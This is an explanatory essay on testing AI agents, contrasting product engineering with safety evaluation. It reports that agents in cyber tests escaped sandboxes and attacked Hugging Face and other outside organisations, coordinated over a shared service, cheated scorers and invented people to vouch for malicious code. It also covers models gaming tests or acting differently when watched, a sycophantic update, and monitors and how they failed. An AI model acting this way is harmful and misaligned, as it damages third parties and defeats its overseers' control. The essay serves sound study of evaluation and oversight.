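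The method greatly reduced awareness. The table compares GPT-5.2's results in real use, in simulated conversations and in three traditional tests.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
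| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, often because they were in a sense tests, with users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of 13 comparable misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

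Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' replies, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past replies and read-only access to some services. Another model was then asked to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated session was chosen 42% of the time.

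An experienced product engineer would know how to sample traffic, protect users' privacy and check a grader. They might also be better than a safety researcher at noticing that the simulation handles a tool differently from the live product. But ordinary traffic contains few of the events that safety teams fear most. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations can't show what people will attempt with an ability that no earlier model had. Safety teams still need tests based on threat models to cover rare failures and new abilities.

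Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to give an independent team a rough idea of which failures are common, at least for OpenAI's chatbots.

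Safety teams can also learn from failures in use. OpenAI turned incidents with a long-running agent into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also improved its behaviour in live use. This resembles product teams' error analysis. Schoen and Nitishinskaya see a danger in repeating the cycle, because the tests are based only on misbehaviour that someone caught. Training a model to do well on them could teach it to behave well only when it expects oversight.

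### Paired tests and transcript review

A paired test gives the model two versions of the same task that differ in one respect. To study test awareness, an evaluator might remove an exam-style heading, a suspicious file name or a statement that the task is a test, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. A product engineer would analyse the results with the same statistics used to compare two versions of a product on the same tasks.

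Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe two versions of a test that differ in the incentive instead. In both, the model is told that it is being evaluated. In one, it is also told that a high score will block its release, and in the other, that a low score will. During training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version where a high score would block release. Knowing about the test couldn't alone explain the increase, since the model was told about it in both versions.

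A pair is harder to interpret when the model behaves the same way in both versions. Its behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can check for the second possibility by having a separate copy of the model classify the transcripts, as Williams and colleagues did. If it labels nearly all of both sets as tests, the comparison provides little evidence about behaviour in real use.

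Transcript review helps detect both cheating and awareness. Meridian Labs lists evaluation awareness among the things its Scout tool can detect, alongside refusals and misconfigured environments. Searching for the word "test" would miss many cases. During o3's training, the model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. OpenAI also has a grader estimate how badly metagaming undermines each result. Thoughts about how the code will be graded may not matter in a test of whether a model can write its reasoning in capital letters, but they could invalidate a test of honesty.

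Product engineers who find a common failure usually change the agent until the failure happens less often. They would have to unlearn that habit when testing for safety. If safety engineers trained a model to stop mentioning tests, it would mention them less, but it might recognise them as often as before, and the engineers would have lost their best evidence that it does. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, because doing so would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

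### How much this matters to product teams

Grader exploitation should worry any team that tests agents. It can make a bad change look like an improvement, and an agent that takes shortcuts in tests may also take them in a customer's project. Clean environments, hidden tests and regular transcript reading are worthwhile even for a small product team.

Evaluation awareness is usually a smaller concern for product teams, because they mostly test ordinary tasks, and a model has little obvious reason to treat a refund request differently if it suspects a test. But the SWE-Bench results show that models think about grading in coding tests too, and OpenAI found significantly more metagaming when it gave Sol impossible coding tasks to see whether it would admit failure. OpenAI also warns that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. A team testing whether its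 agent tells customers the truth, or asks before deleting their files, should therefore make the test look like real work.

Product teams can also compare their test results with live use. If a support agent checks customers' identities in 99% of tests but only 90% of sampled live conversations, the team knows something is wrong, even if the cause is unrealistic test cases rather than the agent recognising the tests.

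## What incident reports show

During 2026, cyber tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. Product tests usually fail less visibly, by passing a version that turns out to be bad for users. Several of the organisations responsible have published accounts of what happened, and the fixes they describe are a good guide to what each kind of engineer needs to know.

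### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The usual cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they reached it through a shared internal service that supplied software packages, according to its technical report. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the test answers there.

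Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20, a day after a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's network.

OpenAI had warnings much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the package service on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with the known holes closed and resumed cyber tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again on July 8.

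Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more gently, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The harsher reading seems fair for June 27, when people looked at the right evidence and let the run continue. The response in July was quick, but engineers handled the incident like an ordinary outage, by finding the flaw and closing it. An ordinary program doesn't then look for another flaw. The incident response leaders also didn't yet know how much the agents were communicating, although the responders in June had already seen the agents' message board.

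The tasks themselves made the problem worse. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A product engineer who followed Anthropic's advice to suspect tasks that no model passes would have checked these 198 first.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. According to Greenblatt (2026), who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and July 13.

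Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at that week. The decision of June 27 and the response of July 19 and 20 fall outside it, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the alerts.

### Open connections at a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on July 23 and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers.

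This was a simpler failure than OpenAI's. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude attacked that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic thinks checking every network path beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, could have helped expose the problem sooner.

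Neither company had known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. US Representative Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Later events support the criticism. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

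Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In a later assessment, it found reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. Researchers reran Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points partway through its transcript, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

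Claude Code's engineers had tested the lines of its system prompt in much the same way. A product engineer might be surprised that the system under investigation leaves a written explanation of its own conduct, and that the explanation can be wrong.

The other companies' cases involved the same contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during cyber tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The blogger Willison (2026) relays Google's later confirmation that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that internet access was "unintentionally made available".

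The four developers' disclosures partly describe the same weakness, so they shouldn't count as four independent signs of carelessness across the industry. They show what can happen when a developer owns the model, a contractor owns the sandbox, and each assumes the other has checked the network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints from security experts that the contractor left key questions unanswered, and notes that the company never said how many incidents there had been.

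### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately left internet access on. It wanted to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, and it gave seven models the kind of access a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

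The actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

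AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Why the reports don't give a failure rate

AISI's report is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs. The rate was ten in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first six runs came from a review of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how dangerous the tests were, because every AISI run had internet access by design, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it, and many of those may have been properly sealed. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs that had an open connection, and probably the number in which the task was also very hard or impossible.

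AISI's figures are not a safe basis for comparing the models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If all 78 runs were independent, the difference would be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.02). But one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs probably went wrong because an earlier one had. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were part of a single line of activity.

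Developers' choices about which incidents to publish further skew the record. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed some, and it found a fourth case because METR had asked for transcripts. A developer that never searches has no incidents to report, so for now a long list may indicate careful searching as much as careless testing.

### Bad releases that passed their tests

The best-known product failure of this kind is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that offline tests looked good and that users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy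 test among those it used to approve releases, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

By April 27, user reactions and internal checks had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and the next day began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

People tend to approve of flattery, so an A/B test that measures approval will favour a flattering model, and more data would only have made that result more certain. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the test and the new reward both relied on user approval, the test couldn't expose the problem.

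This was a quality failure, because people asking for an opinion got worthless praise. It was also a safety failure, because the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. Either an alignment evaluation or a product team's error analysis could have caught the problem. OpenAI's researchers had discussed sycophancy for some time, but nobody had built a release test for it. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early.

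A few months later, Anthropic's users complained, but the tests showed little. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The first appeared on August 5 and sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected less than 1% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers.

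Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the live systems, where the faults were. Users again noticed the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 before tests detected them.

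### Who noticed, and how soon

| Failure | Time until the organisation found the cause | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in | Hugging Face's disclosure and an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
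| AISI | 3 days | General security monitoring |
| GPT-4o update | 2 days | Users and internal checks |
| Claude, August 2025 | About a month | Users |
| Claude Code memory bug | More than a week | Users |

Users reported the problem in all three product cases. They knew which company's product had failed, and many of them said so. If an escaped agent attacks an organisation, the organisation may not notice, and even if it does, it has no obvious reason to suspect a safety test. Safety engineers therefore have to build a way to detect these failures, while product engineers can rely partly on user reports.

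Correct warnings help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's expert testers were right about GPT-4o, and its monitoring tool raised a correct alarm on June 27. Anthropic had a similar problem in training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which models train) for about a month, and flagged over 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and loopholes.

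Hindsight makes these decisions look worse than they were. Incident reports leave out the launches that went ahead despite an expert's unease and caused no problems. We don't know how often that happens, so we can't say whether OpenAI should stop a launch whenever a tester has a vague doubt. A more modest lesson is to decide beforehand who may stop a release or a test, and on what evidence.

### Practices that carry over

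A good product operations engineer already knows much of what the safety teams have since adopted. Product teams release a new version to a few users before releasing it to everyone. Similarly, Anthropic now asks outside testers to let the model probe a sandbox under close supervision before they start hundreds or thousands of runs. OpenAI is setting severity levels for alerts and naming the people who may pause or end an activity, as companies commonly do for website outages.

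Anthropic describes its review as part of a "blameless postmortem culture". In software operations, this means looking for the conditions that allowed a mistake instead of someone to punish, so that people will report what they know. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its cause. This could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

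Some direct evidence also suggests that people can make the move. In spring 2026, before it knew of any of these incidents, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. This evidence is limited because the engineers were strengthening the company's systems rather than designing evaluations, and Anthropic concedes that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It is still relevant because several of the failed tests lacked reliable infrastructure and working alerts.

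### Treating the test as a hazardous operation

A product team that ships a bad update can restore the old version, but OpenAI could only stop its agents, not undo their entry into Hugging Face. A dangerous-capability evaluation also removes the product's normal protections. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the normal Codex scaffold and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the test. Evaluators can't leave those protections on, so they have to make the test safe by other means.

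After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By August 31 both had resumed under new rules, which Anthropic asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. Cyber evaluations now run without internet access by default, and the tester checks that the model has no access before each one. The model first tries to escape its sandbox under human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester also confirms that every task has a solution.

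The prompt has to state, as an instruction, which systems and actions are within bounds. If someone has left a connection open, "you do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, whereas "you should not access the internet" is still clear. Penetration testers agree on similar limits with the client before they begin.

During the run, a monitor given these limits checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person. The runs in the four Anthropic incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a supervisor would have had plenty of time to step in.

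It is less certain how well such monitors work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic retrospectively tested similar monitors on its first three incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they, like the model itself, accepted its argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Both companies were testing on incidents they had already studied, so an unfamiliar kind of failure would be a harder test.

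Large evaluations are hard to stop without dedicated tools. On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert at OpenAI and the first steps to end the ExploitGym runs. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything using the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. It is now building a way to halt all work of a given type at once. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers.

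That rule would be too strict for most products, since taking a service offline hurts its users. Pausing a test mainly wastes time and computing, so a safety team can tolerate many more false alarms. Some product teams need similar caution. For example, if a test of a support agent can send real emails or issue real refunds, the team should check those connections before running it and know how to cut them off.

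Each stopped run also leaves a gap in the results, much as cheating did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators should decide before they start how to score stopped runs, and publish how many there were.
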